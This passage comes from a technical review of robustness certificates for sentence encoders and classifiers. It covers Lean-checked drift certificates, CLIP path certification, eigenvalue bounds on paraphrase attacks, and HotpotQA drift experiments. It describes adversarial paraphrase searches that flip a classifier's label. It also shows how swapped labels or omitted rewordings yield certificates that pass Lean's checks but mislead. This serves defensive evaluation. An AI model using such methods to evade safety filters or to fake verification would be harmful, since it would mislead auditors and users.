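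Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding error" for cases where a sentence of another class falls inside a verified region. They propose reporting how often this happens alongside verifiability and generalisability. Measuring it requires correctly labelled sentences, so it depends on the same kind of judgement as Koomullil's two lists. To improve the rewordings, Casadio and colleagues suggest human checks and filters based on shared words or cosine similarity. A cosine filter again relies on an encoder to compare meanings.

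What counts as an error also depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues include added negations among the harmless changes to robot questions, because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity. They exclude negations from the medical data, because "no pain when straightening knee" may no longer be a medical query.

The consequences of an embedding error depend on which class the region represents. If the chatbot discloses its identity to someone who asked whether it enjoys conversation, the reply is odd but harmless. If a region is supposed to contain only safe messages, an error lets through a dangerous message that has been verified as safe. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter has to catch.

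Training on the regions can make the classifier label too many messages as robot questions. With an encoder of 2.7 billion parameters, this training raised the share of robot questions that the classifier caught from 87.29% to 99.80%, but the share of its positive labels that were correct fell from 96.74% to 60.18%. If the two classes are equally common in the test set, the classifier now mislabels about 66% of the other messages as robot questions. A classifier that labeled every message as a robot question would have a verifiability of 100%, just as an encoder with a single output has a drift radius of zero. Results were better with the smallest encoder, where the classifier caught 98.63% of robot questions and 84.97% of its positive labels were correct.

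### A change of meaning as a path

A box around a sentence's embedding contains everything nearby, in whatever directions the sentence's rewordings moved. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, instead certify what happens as one chosen property changes. They work with CLIP, which embeds images and texts in the same space and classifies an image by choosing the label whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

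Two prompts define the change, for example "A photo of a gyoza" and "A photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. The method splits the image embedding into a part in this plane and a part at right angles to it, then rotates the first part towards the second prompt and leaves the other part alone. The result is a path along the unit sphere. If φ is the angle of rotation, the gap between the scores of any two labels along the path has the form

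A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C are numbers that the software can calculate. This expression crosses zero at most twice in a full turn unless it is zero everywhere, so the software can find exactly where the answer changes. On a scale from 0 for the original picture to 1 for the full change, one picture of gyoza keeps its label until 0.77 and then becomes a samosa. When the second prompt asks for a soft photo, the label changes to dumplings at 0.63.

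The calculation is exact, but it assumes that cosine similarity to a prompt measures how strongly an image has the property. *Similarity Is Not Logic* found that cosine comparison in models of this type handles the word "not" poorly, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. A path also has no width, so the embedding of another photo of triangular gyoza will almost certainly lie beside it rather than on it.

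To cover such photos, Yang and colleagues assume that an image and a matching text are at most δ apart. The condition for ranking two documents, with labels in place of documents and δ in place of R_inv, then gives the parts of the path where the answer also holds for every embedding within δ. They tried several values of δ but did not measure the actual mismatch.

Yang and colleagues also measured the share of each path on which the label stays the same, and compared it with the share for a path fitted through a series of photos. For car colour, the two shares differed by 11.3 percentage points on average, compared with 32.8 for an older method that draws a straight line between two images. For aircraft backgrounds, the new method did slightly worse than the older one, at 14.9 points against 13.0. These comparisons are not fully independent of the model, because the team ordered the photos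 by the model's own similarity scores.

For the dose instruction, a path through embedding space from the "20 mg" version to the "200 mg" version would show where a drift check's decision changes. Most points on that path don't correspond to any sentence, however, and the check needs to be right only at the two ends.

### Continuous regions and paraphrase search

Casadio and colleagues use a generator to produce paraphrases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, instead count a text as a paraphrase if a second encoder places it within a distance η of the original. They then ask how far such a text can move the vector that the classifier uses.

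Suppose a sentence can change in two independent ways. For every 0.1 that the first change moves the second encoder's embedding, it moves the classifier's vector by 0.2. The second change moves the classifier's vector by 1 for the same 0.1. An attacker would use the second change, with a ratio of 10. If η is 0.05, the classifier's vector can move by 0.5. In general, the square of the largest ratio is the top generalised eigenvalue of two matrices that describe how the two models respond to small changes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call it λ*. If γ is the distance from the classifier's vector to the point where its answer changes, no paraphrase can change the answer as long as

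η √λ* ≤ γ

The number √λ* is a local Lipschitz constant. Sentences have no built-in distance between them, so the second encoder supplies one. The condition is exact only if both models respond linearly. It also treats text as continuous, for example by allowing a mixture of several words at one position.

The theory was tested on FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, using the smallest encoder from Casadio and colleagues to measure meaning. Within the linear model, the condition typically overestimated the dangerous movement by a factor of about 5 to 11, because the worst direction of movement was rarely the one that changes FinBERT's output.

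In practice, an attacker tries a finite list of paraphrases. If one of them changes the answer, the classifier is vulnerable. If none does, the search rules out changes only for the paraphrases on the list, unless the list is dense enough. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove how dense it has to be. Suppose every point in a slightly smaller region has a candidate within 0.1η. A failed search then rules out, in the linear model, any change of answer within 0.8η. With 32 independent directions, the smallest number they used for the mixtures of words, a volume calculation shows that this would take at least 9³² candidates, or about 3 × 10³⁰.

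With a median of 35 paraphrases per sentence, the paper's search found a change of answer for 39% of 185 sentences. With four candidates per sentence, it found one for 11%. The linear model predicted that 97% were vulnerable. The true share is hard to determine because the search misses paraphrases and the linear model exaggerates larger movements. The paper also reports a correlation calculated from 184 sentences whose answer changed at some distance, which is hard to reconcile with the 39%. The theory was more useful for ranking sentences by risk. Its score distinguished sentences that had a successful paraphrase within the median distance from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.91.

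Even a successful search proves a mistake only if the second encoder measures similarity of meaning correctly. In the Fulbright example, with SONAR as the second encoder and a distance limit of 0.25, the negation, at 0.20, would count as a paraphrase, while the harmless insertion of "very well", at 0.28, would not. A classifier that correctly changed its answer after the negation would then count as vulnerable.

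## Machine-checked certificates and the assumptions they leave unproved

Someone told that an instruction has a drift radius of 0.28 must either trust the sender or repeat the calculation. Koomullil's certificate, published in May 2026, makes the calculation easy to repeat. The sender puts the texts, vectors and radii in a file. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then confirms that the numbers are consistent. Anything Lean can't confirm has to appear as a named assumption.

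Lecture notes from MIT compare Lean proofs to the certificates used in cryptography, short objects that anyone can check efficiently. Finding a proof may take months, but a small program called the kernel can check each step. We then have to trust the kernel, but not the person or AI system that found the proof.

### What the file contains

| Part of the file | Condition that Lean checks |
|---|---|
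| The text and its two lists of variants | Each list has as many vectors as texts |
| The recorded vectors | None is longer than 1 |
| R_inv² | At least the squared distance to every listed rewording |
| R_sig² | At most the squared distance to every listed meaning-changing edit |
| Δ² | Equals R_sig² − R_inv² |
| The paraphrase oracle: both lists have correct labels | None, because Lean takes this as an assumption |

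Lean also checks the robust similarity bound as a general theorem about such files. Under this theorem, the square of the change in similarity is at most R_inv². The theorem doesn't include a threshold, so Koomullil compares the bound with the decision margin in ordinary prose.

The file may record a larger R_inv² or a smaller R_sig² than necessary. Either error reduces the recorded gap, so a careless sender can understate the gap between the recorded vectors but not overstate it.

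None of these conditions involves the encoder. Lean counts the vectors but doesn't check whether each one came from its text, so a file that paired the dose instruction with the embedding of a soup recipe could pass. *TorchLean* (2026) ties the check more closely to the network when its weights are available. Outside programs calculate bounds, and Lean checks them against a formal description of the network's computation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) verifies the code of a program that issues robustness certificates. Koomullil's method doesn't need the weights, but it relies on record-keeping to link each text to its vector.

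### Fractions and rounding

The file stores every number as a fraction because Lean can compare fractions exactly. Squaring the distances avoids square roots. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (24/25, 7/25) both have length 1, and their squared distance is

(1/25)² + (7/25)² = 2/25 = 0.08

The distance, √0.08, is irrational, so we check a margin by comparing its square with 0.08. A margin of 0.30 is large enough because 0.30² = 0.09, but 0.28 is too small because 0.28² = 0.0784.

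Commercial services return embeddings as floating-point numbers. Koomullil's procedure saves the service's reply and its settings, along with hashes (short fingerprints of files) that identify the model version and tokenizer. The software then converts the vectors to fractions by a fixed rule and adds a rounding allowance, ε, to R_inv².

We can calculate how large the allowance has to be. If rounding moves each vector by at most δ, the true distance is at most 2δ more than the recorded distance D. Its square is therefore larger by at most

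ε = 4δD + 4δ²

If the software cuts off each entry after six decimal places, δ is at most 0.000055 for an embedding with 3,072 entries, the output size of the larger encoder in Koomullil's experiments. If D² is 0.08, the allowance is then 0.00006. With three decimal places, the allowance would be 0.075, almost as large as D². Cutting off digits also keeps a unit vector from becoming slightly longer than 1, which could happen if entries were rounded to the nearest digit.

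Koomullil describes this allowance only for rewordings. R_sig² also needs one, but it is subtracted instead of added. The measured similarity can be off by up to 2δ because the software rounds both the query and the document.

An auditor can use a hash to check that nobody has changed the saved reply since the operator recorded the hash, but not that the reply came from the encoder. To confirm the source, the auditor would have to call the service again, or the provider would have to sign its replies.

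### The audit of axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats three axioms as standard and harmless. A theorem that depends on an axiom its author added holds only if that axiom is sound.

Koomullil accepts a certificate if the kernel accepts it and its axiom list contains only the three standard axioms and any assumptions that the certificate declares. This excludes proofs finished with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which appears in the list as an axiom. Koomullil's Lean project contains 46 audited definitions and theorems. Seventeen use no axioms, but the embedding certificate is not one of them.

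The list of axioms can also show that a proof relies on compiled code. Lean can run a long calculation as a compiled program and accept the answer, which is faster but requires trusting the compiler. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) reports a theorem that depends on the three standard axioms and 1,215 more for such calculations.

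Koomullil avoids compiled calculations and cites the absence of an axiom called Lean.ofReduceBool as evidence. However, Breitner announced in *Heads up* (February 2026) that Lean would stop using this axiom for compiled calculations and create a separate axiom for each result. The change took effect in version 4.29, and Koomullil used a test release of 4.30, so Lean.ofReduceBool would be absent even if the proofs had used compiled calculations. The audit rule still works because it rejects every undeclared axiom, whatever its name.

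A dishonest sender is harder to guard against. The Lean Language Reference warns that the list of axioms is reliable only if the people who wrote the imported code are honest. For untrusted proofs, including unreviewed ones written by AI, it recommends a tool called comparator. The auditor writes the statements to be proved in a separate trusted file. Comparator then builds the submission in isolation, checks that its statements match those in the trusted file, and can run several independent kernels on the proofs. Koomullil's audit relies on one kernel and the list of axioms, which is weak protection for a regulator who suspects the sender of cheating.

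### Four tiers of assumption

Koomullil sorts the assumptions into four tiers:

| Tier | Example | Could a proof replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's standard axioms | Equivalent statements are equal | They are part of the system's foundations |
| Standard mathematics | The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality | Yes |
| Cryptography | Two files with the same hash are infeasible to find | Koomullil expects so, but no proof is known |
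| Judgements by models or people | The paraphrase oracle | No |

The embedding theorem uses two mathematical placeholders. One is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which follows from an identity for vectors of equal length:

‖u‖²‖v‖² − ⟨u, v⟩² = the sum of (uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ)² over all pairs i < j

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The other placeholder is for the identity ⟨u − v, w⟩ = ⟨u, w⟩ − ⟨v, w⟩, which follows from multiplying out the brackets. Both proofs use only school algebra, so someone could write them in Lean.

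Writing them would also expose a mistake in Koomullil's printed version of the subtraction rule, which applies to lists of any length, even though Lean's entry-by-entry subtraction stops at the end of the shorter list. Let u and w be [1] and v be an empty list. Then u − v is empty, so its dot product with w is 0. But if the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up as usual, ⟨u, w⟩ − ⟨v, w⟩ is 1 − 0 = 1. The rule would therefore imply 0 = 1.

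The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains that Lean can't check whether a new axiom is true, and that a false one can be used to prove anything, such as 2 = 5. Until someone corrects the false axiom, Lean's approval of the similarity bound is not good evidence for it. The bound is still correct for real embeddings, because an encoder always returns vectors of the same length and the ordinary proof covers that case. Requiring equal lengths in both the axiom and the file would fix the problem.

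Koomullil also expects the cryptographic assumptions to disappear once someone describes a hash function such as SHA-256 in Lean. A description would let Lean calculate hashes, but it wouldn't prove that collisions are hard to find. There are more possible files than hashes, so collisions exist, and the difficulty of finding one is an unproved conjecture. The protection of the saved records depends on this conjecture, but the similarity bound doesn't.

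The paraphrase oracle, a different kind of assumption, is an undefined relation in the Lean code between a text and two lists of variants. A certificate requires a proof that this relation holds, but nothing else in the project establishes when it does. The deployer therefore has to add an axiom asserting that it holds for the particular text and lists, as Koomullil does in a worked example. A definition such as "pharmacists would read both instructions the same way" wouldn't remove the need for an assumption, because someone would still have to find out how pharmacists read them and enter the answer as an axiom.

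### The case for a named assumption

Koomullil distinguishes checking that the kernel calculated a property correctly from checking that the property is the right one. Lean does only the calculation, and Koomullil says that a poor paraphraser can produce a certificate that is correct but misleading.

This is arguably still progress. Every similarity check depends on a judgement about meaning, and usually nobody writes it down. An operator who sets a cache's threshold to 0.90 has decided that pairs scoring above it can share an answer, but there may be no record of which pairs the operator considered. With a certificate, a pharmacist who doesn't understand the encoder can read the list of rewordings and object to a particular entry, and someone with no medical knowledge can check the arithmetic.

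The record also helps explain failures. If a drift check with a sufficient margin rejects a rewording that is on the list, either the encoder's output has changed or the software isn't applying the rule correctly. If the rejected rewording isn't on the list, the list was too short. If the check accepts a listed "rewording" that changes the dose, the label was wrong. A similarity score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, which have different remedies.

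Koomullil also requires the deployer to keep evidence for the oracle from labelled examples, state which kinds of input it covers, and re-evaluate it every quarter and whenever the paraphraser changes. A certificate without this evidence doesn't count as auditable, even if it passes every check in Lean. The three language models that labelled Koomullil's test data mostly agreed with each other, so the judgement need not be arbitrary.

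Other Lean projects divide the work similarly. *An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network Design* (2026) checks axioms automatically after every code change and pairs 33 formal statements with plain-language explanations, because the checks can't establish that a statement has the intended physical meaning. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* distinguishes the axioms a proof uses from the point where an unproved outside assumption enters.

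### Swapping two labels

A named assumption is useful only if someone examines it. Suppose the dose instruction has the embedding (1, 0), the rewording "Do not give more than 20 mg" has (24/25, 7/25), and the reversal "The dose must exceed 20 mg" has (40/41, 9/41). The squared distances from the original are 2/25 for the rewording and 2/41 for the reversal. These vectors are invented, but they follow the pattern of the Fulbright example, where a negation moved the embedding less than a harmless insertion.

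One file labels the two sentences correctly, and the other swaps them:

| | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| R_inv² | 0.080 | 0.049 |
| R_sig² | 0.049 | 0.080 |
| Δ² | −0.031 | 0.031 |
| Margin needed for a stable decision | more than 0.283 | more than 0.221 |
| Conditions checked by Lean | all met | all met |

Lean accepts both files. Their axiom names can be identical, so the audit gives no warning. Both files could be in the same Lean project without contradiction, because the oracle has no definition that rules out either labelling.

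The false certificate also looks better than the correct one. The correct certificate has a negative gap, which Koomullil treats as a sign that the encoder has failed on this text. The false one has a positive gap and needs a smaller margin. For a decision with a margin of 0.25, only the false certificate guarantees stability, which here means that the reversal gets the same decision as the original instruction.

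If the encoder moved the reversal farther than the rewording, the same label swap would turn a positive gap negative, and someone might notice the mistake. This encoder doesn't, so the swapped labels produce a positive gap that hides the error. A positive gap therefore can't be used to check the labels.

### Declaring fewer rewordings

Adding rewordings can only weaken the guarantee, so a deployer can strengthen it by leaving some out. Suppose three rewordings drift by 0.08, 0.12 and 0.28, and the decision margin is 0.15. The full list doesn't give a certificate, because 0.28 exceeds the margin. If the deployer deletes the third rewording, the certificate is valid, although the encoder and the decision haven't changed.

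The extreme case is an empty list. With no rewordings, R_inv² has nothing to exceed, so the deployer can record a value of practically zero. With no meaning-changing edits, the deployer can set R_sig² to a million, although the squared distance between two unit vectors is never more than 4. The printed conditions allow both cases. *ProofGate*, which audits proofs written by AI systems, treats vacuously true statements as a separate problem from hidden axioms. The distinction matters here because the axioms in these files would look normal.

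Requiring at least 25 rewordings would not help much, because the deployer could add copies that differ only in spacing. Koomullil advises deployers to declare a restrictive list for short queries, where encoders often fail the comparison. This is honest if users know that the certificate covers only, say, spelling and punctuation. But Koomullil's proposed summary for each answer contains a hash of the full certificate, not the list, so a user who reads only the summary can't see what the deployer left out. Having someone else write the list before the deployer measures any drift would be a better safeguard.

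### What 25 rewordings cover

Even an accurate list of rewordings is finite. Koomullil's experiments use 25 generated rewordings per text, which raises the question of how likely a 26th is to move the embedding farther than any of them did.

If the 25 rewordings and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 26 is equally likely, then each has the same chance of having the largest drift. The next one therefore has a 1/26 chance, or 3.8%, of drifting further than the other 25, and ties can only lower it. If a service certifies 10,000 texts and then receives one new rewording of each, up to 385 rewordings on average could fall outside their drift radius. The certificate doesn't cover those rewordings, although the decision may stay the same.

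The figure of 1/26 is an average over many lists. To make a statement about one list, we can assume that the generator draws each rewording independently. Let q be the share of its possible rewordings that drift farther than the recorded maximum. If we pick out the worst share q in advance, the probability that 25 draws miss it completely is (1 − q)²⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113

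With 95% confidence, at most about 11% of the generator's rewordings exceed the drift radius. Lowering this bound to 1% takes 299 rewordings, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

These assumptions are easy to violate. If a language model generates 25 different rewordings in one reply, the obvious ones may come first, so a 26th could differ more from the original text than the earlier ones do. Removing duplicates makes the draws dependent. If the deployer deletes the rewordings with the largest drift, neither calculation applies.

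A bigger problem is that both figures describe phrasings from the generator rather than from real users. Suppose 40% of users' phrasings are of kinds the generator never produces, such as dictated fragments or abbreviations used on a ward, and the other 60% follow the generator's distribution. Then up to 40% + 0.60 × 11.3% ≈ 47% of users' phrasings could exceed the radius. No percentage of this kind protects against an attacker who searches for a bad wording.

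### The pipeline budget

An assistant that answers from documents may embed a question, retrieve documents, check the evidence and decide whether to answer. Koomullil combines the certificates for these stages into one number, the largest disturbance that can't change the final result.

Each stage i has a gain gᵢ, which is a Lipschitz constant, and a margin mᵢ, which is the disturbance it can tolerate. A disturbance reaches stage i multiplied by all the earlier gains, so the budget is

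B = the smallest value of mᵢ / (g₁ · … · gᵢ₋₁)

A stage that produces a decision has a gain of zero as long as the disturbance stays below the stage's margin, because the decision does not change and later stages receive identical input. The formula is sound if every margin correctly measures how much disturbance its stage can tolerate.

For the embedding stage, however, Koomullil uses R_inv as the margin. In a seven-stage example, R_inv is 0.12. The second stage has a margin of 50 and a gain of zero, so the budget is 0.12. Switching to an encoder whose embeddings drift by up to 0.30 under rewording raises the budget to 0.30. An encoder that gives every text the same vector is perfectly stable, but its budget is zero. An application that requires a minimum budget could therefore reject the more stable encoder.

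The next stage's margin of 50 doesn't prevent this. If the margin is a distance between embeddings, it never matters, because unit vectors are at most 2 apart. If it counts votes or paraphrases, it can't be compared with 0.12.

Koomullil's clinical example has another inconsistency. The 50 rewordings drift by up to 0.118, but the summary guarantees the result only for drift below a budget of 0.06, so at least one of the rewordings used to measure the drift is outside the guarantee. The numbers are illustrative, but the same mistake could occur with real ones. Koomullil warns elsewhere that a tolerance, where larger is better, needs a different field from a drift bound, where smaller is better.

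The budget should use the decision margin, |s − θ|, where s is the pair's similarity, and the drift radius has to fit within it. Including the allowances for rounding, the condition is

√(R_inv² + ε) + 2δ < |s − θ|

The table compares two encoders that give a pair the same decision margin, ignoring rounding:

| | Stable encoder | Unstable encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Drift radius | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Decision margin | 0.15 | 0.15 |
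| Koomullil's budget | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Budget based on the margin | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Certificate for the listed rewordings | yes | no |

If later stages are also sensitive to continuous changes in the embedding, their margins can lower the budget further, as in Koomullil's formula. The angular bound can raise the tolerance somewhat.

The corrected budget can be very small for a search. If later stages use every document above the threshold, the margin is the distance between the threshold and the similarity closest to it. Suppose 1,000 documents have similarities scattered evenly between 0.65 and 0.85, and the threshold is 0.75. The closest similarity is typically about 0.0001 from the threshold, so almost any rewording would exceed the budget. A drift check compares each new version with one known instruction, so its margin can be large enough for the budget to be useful.

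## Experiments measuring paraphrase drift against meaning-changing edits

In May 2026, Koomullil published two pilot experiments that measured the selective gap on real text from HotpotQA, a public set of questions that usually need facts from two Wikipedia articles. The first pilot tested the questions, and most had a negative gap. The second tested paragraphs that contain the supporting facts, and almost all had a positive gap.

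### The first pilot

GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 questions, which were typically 10 to 20 tokens long. The rewordings ranged from surface changes to capitals, spacing or punctuation to heavy restructuring. The meaning-changing edits swapped a named entity, introduced a negation or changed a single attribute, such as a date or a number. In the dose instruction, replacing 20 mg with 200 mg would be an attribute change.

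Three other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked every variant and unanimously accepted 95.0% of them. Koomullil reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two judges beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The lowest kappa for any pair of judges was 0.887. If the judges' labels split roughly 25 to 15, this pair agreed on about 95% of the variants.

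Koomullil embedded everything with two encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the smaller, publicly downloadable all-mpnet-base-v2. Before running the pilots, Koomullil registered the share of texts that needed a positive gap for the test to pass.

| Texts | Encoder | Registered minimum | Positive gap (95% interval) | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 209 questions | text-embedding-3-large | 80% | 29.7% (23.4–35.9%) | −0.070 |
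| 209 questions | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 60% | 19.6% (14.4–24.9%) | −0.109 |
| 64 paragraphs | text-embedding-3-large | 70% | 100% (94.4–100%) | 0.390 |
| 64 paragraphs | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 55% | 98.4% (91.6–100%) | 0.419 |

Both encoders fell far short of the minimum for questions. For unit vectors, the gap is twice the difference between two cosines, so a median of −0.070 means the least similar rewording typically scored 0.035 below the most similar meaning-changing edit. A drift check for such a question has to reject a legitimate rewording or accept a changed meaning.

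### How strict the test is

Pairing each of the 25 rewordings with each of the 15 meaning-changing edits gives 375 pairs. An encoder passes only if it places the edit farther from the original than the rewording in every pair.

If an encoder couldn't distinguish rewordings from changes of meaning, every ordering of the 40 variants by distance would be equally likely, and the chance of a positive gap would be about 1 in 40 billion. text-embedding-3-large produces a positive gap 29.7% of the time, so it responds to meaning to some extent.

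Rare labelling errors also matter, because one variant can decide the result. If 1% of the variants had the wrong label, and the errors were independent, a third of the questions would contain at least one mislabelled variant. The high kappa makes widespread confusion about the labels unlikely. Koomullil argues that it also rules out a measurement artefact, but judges can agree and still be wrong, and GPT-5-mini was judging text written by a model from the same family.

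### Which edits caused the failures

Koomullil then repeated the comparison with one type of rewording and one type of edit at a time. These are the published results for text-embedding-3-large:

| Rewordings | Meaning-changing edits | Positive gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface changes | Entity swaps | 96.7% | 0.345 |
| Synonyms | Entity swaps | 91.3% | 0.310 |
| Surface changes | Negations | 86.5% | 0.170 |
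| Reordering | Entity swaps | 86.1% | 0.298 |
| Paraphrases | Entity swaps | 84.7% | 0.290 |
| Synonyms | Negations | 83.6% | 0.136 |
| Reordering | Attribute changes | 45.5% | −0.022 |
| Paraphrases | Attribute changes | 45.0% | −0.022 |

The other encoder had the same pattern with lower percentages, at 93.8% for surface changes against entity swaps and 34.0% for paraphrases against attribute changes.

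Koomullil did not register this breakdown in advance and treats the high percentages as hypotheses for later tests. Shorter lists also raise the percentages by construction. If the types were equally common, each row would compare five rewordings with five edits, giving 25 pairs instead of 375. The rows are still comparable if their lists have similar lengths, and the results are much worse for attribute changes than for entity swaps.

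No single combination accounts for all the failures. A question with a positive gap on the full lists must also have one in every row of the table. The gap was positive for 62 questions on the full lists and for 94 when paraphrases were compared with attribute changes, the hardest comparison in the table. The remaining 32 of those 94 questions must therefore have failed at least one other comparison.

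Koomullil also compared each type of edit with all the rewordings together. The gap was positive for 79% of questions with entity swaps, 60% with negations and 38% with attribute changes. When surface changes were compared with all the edits together, the gap was positive for 64% of questions.

These figures also limit the pass rate for a combination missing from the table, surface changes against attribute changes. At least 64% of questions must pass, since that many pass with surface changes against all three types of edit. The other 36% fail against at least one type. Entity swaps can explain at most 3.3 percentage points of these failures and negations at most 13.5, so attribute changes must cause failures in at least 19% of questions, assuming there are no other types of edit.

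This matters for the dose instruction. Koomullil warns that attribute changes are a known weakness in areas such as clinical dosage. One suggested remedy is to declare a list without heavy paraphrases. But for about a fifth or more of these questions, changing capitals, spacing or punctuation moved the embedding at least as far as changing an attribute did. Removing heavy paraphrases would therefore reduce the failures but would not make an attribute check dependable.

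Koomullil attributes the overall result to the encoders responding mainly to how much of the wording has changed. A negation changes one or two words of a short question, while a thorough paraphrase changes most of them. Frias found the same pattern with nine encoder configurations and 20 instructions or hypotheses. When the wording was not matched, reversing the meaning moved the embedding less than restating the text in all 180 cases. This comparison mixes the effects of meaning and the number of changed words. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) avoids part of the problem by adding the same number of tokens in both conditions, either "not" or something that preserves the meaning.

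The advantage of entity swaps may not carry over to other material. In *Invariant Atoms* (2026), entity swaps were harder to separate from close paraphrases than predicate swaps, such as replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" in a request about domestic cats. The separation ratio was 0.65–1.15 for entities and 2.26–4.02 for predicates. That study used features learned from a language model's internal representations, so it doesn't contradict Koomullil's result for sentence encoders. Some entities are also much more alike than others, so replacing a film title with an unrelated one probably moves an embedding farther than replacing a drug with another of the same class.

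### The paragraph result

For the second pilot, Koomullil kept the generator, judges and encoders but replaced the questions with 64 paragraphs with a median length of about 110 tokens. The gap was positive for every paragraph with text-embedding-3-large and for 63 of 64 with the other encoder. Every combination of edit types reached 100% with text-embedding-3-large. The median gap for paraphrases against attribute changes rose from −0.022 on questions to 0.465 on paragraphs, which is larger than the median for the easiest combination on questions.

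Length could plausibly make rewordings less disruptive. A reworded paragraph usually keeps its names and its subject, so the drift radius may be smaller than for a question. This would bring the gap closer to zero or make it slightly positive. It can't produce a gap of 0.39, because R_inv² can't fall below zero. R_sig² must therefore be at least 0.39 for half of the paragraphs, which means that

cos(original, nearest meaning-changing edit) ≤ 1 − 0.39/2 = 0.805

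This limit applies to the edit closest to the original, so all the others scored lower. Most of the rewordings changed the search results, so they must have moved the embedding, which means the real cosines are also below the limit. For example, if the least similar rewording of a paragraph had a cosine of 0.90, a gap of 0.39 would put the nearest edit at 0.705.

A cosine of 0.805 is surprisingly low for a small edit to a long text. In the equal-weight word-count model that gave a cosine of 6/7 for the dose instruction, replacing one word in a paragraph of 110 different words gives a cosine of 109/110, or 0.991. Lowering it to 0.805 would require replacing about 21 words. Modern encoders don't count words, and a single word can change the vectors of all the others. Still, it is hard to see why changing one date would move the embedding as far as replacing a fifth of the paragraph does in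 the word-count model.

The edits may have been larger than their labels suggest. When asked to swap an entity, GPT-5 could have replaced a name throughout the paragraph and changed the surrounding facts to fit. It could also have shortened the passage, in which case the pilot would partly measure the effect of length. Shortening looks less likely, because Koomullil says that the cost of generating variants rose in proportion to passage length. But that cost covers rewordings and edits together, and it doesn't show how many words each edit changed.

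The paper gives no examples of the paragraph edits, and the result remains unexplained. Koomullil's public archive is supposed to include the cached embeddings, each variant's drift and the judges' full replies. Counting the words each edit changed would be a simple check of whether the edits were small. Until someone does this, the pilot is weak evidence that encoders reliably detect a small change of meaning in a paragraph.

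### Similar tests on newer encoders

No one appears to have replicated Koomullil's two-list design on encoders from 2026. Two related studies give reason to doubt that longer texts are easier.

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested texts averaging 116 words, from sources including Wikipedia and scientific abstracts. A language model produced two versions of each text. One was a near-copy with a single altered fact, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium", and the other kept the facts but changed the style. The encoder was F2LLM-v2-80M, a small, recent model with 80 million parameters.

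| | Cosine with the original | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy with one altered fact | 0.9919 | 0.016 |
| Rewrite with the same facts | 0.8269 | 0.346 |

These are averages over 8,327 texts. With one rewording and one edit per text, the average gap is −0.330, and it is positive for only 0.42% of the texts. The gap was positive for 100% of Koomullil's paragraphs, even though their lists of rewordings and edits were far longer, which should have made a positive gap harder to achieve.

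The rewrites in Adeola's study are an unusually hard test, because the instructions asked for versions 1.5 to 5 times as long as the original. The rewrites averaged 574 words. The average gap was smaller, at −0.239, in the quarter of texts with the least expansion, but even these rewrites could be up to 3.56 times as long as the original. Drift checks would rarely involve such padded rewrites, so the 0.42% can't be used as an estimate for ordinary use.

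Differences in length don't affect the near-copies, however, because they were almost exactly as long as the originals. Their squared distance was about a twenty-fourth of the minimum that Koomullil's median implies. The encoder doesn't give every pair a high score either, since its average cosine was 0.30 on short image captions that contradict each other. A different encoder could be more sensitive to single facts, but a difference this large suggests that the two studies made very different kinds of edits.

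Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, tested the effect of length. They took an English text and its translation, then changed the meaning of one English sentence by negating it, swapping who did what to whom, or replacing a word with its antonym or a more general term. An encoder passes if the translation is closer to the original English text than to the altered one. If we treat the translation as the anchor, this test checks the sign of the selective gap with one entry on each list.

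Averaged over the encoders, accuracy was 15.4% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences in one collection and 16.0% lower in another. Each edit changed only one sentence, and a manual check of 200 pairs per collection found at least 99% of them valid. The encoders all had fewer than 600 million parameters, and several came out between 2024 and 2026. The averages include many languages that the encoders handle badly, so the size of the drop may not apply to English alone, but its direction is the opposite of what Koomullil found.

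The same study found that negation was the easiest of the four changes to detect. Koomullil's definition of a meaning-changing edit includes role reversal, such as changing "the nurse called the doctor" to "the doctor called the nurse", but the published breakdown has no results for it. The pilots therefore leave out a type of edit that keeps nearly all the words and that newer encoders often miss.

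Training can make an encoder more sensitive to factual changes. Adeola fine-tuned the small encoder to place each rewrite closer to the original than its altered near-copy. The average cosine rose to 0.9823 for rewrites and fell to 0.9495 for near-copies, so the average gap became positive. But the rewrite was closer for only 29.37% of the texts. You couldn't see this from the average gap alone, because large positive gaps in a minority of texts outweighed small negative gaps in many others. Training also reduced the share of correct results from 98.84% to 88.36% when the task was to find other versions of the same text in a large collection.

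### Predicting changes in the top ten

Koomullil also tested whether the drift radius predicts which rewordings change a search engine's top ten documents. The test calculated R_inv from 70% of each text's rewordings and made predictions for the other 30%. Koomullil scored the predictions with F1, which is

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (all alarms + all real changes)

A perfect predictor scores 1. The registered minimum was 0.65 for questions and 0.40 for paragraphs. The last column below gives the score of a rule that always predicts a change.

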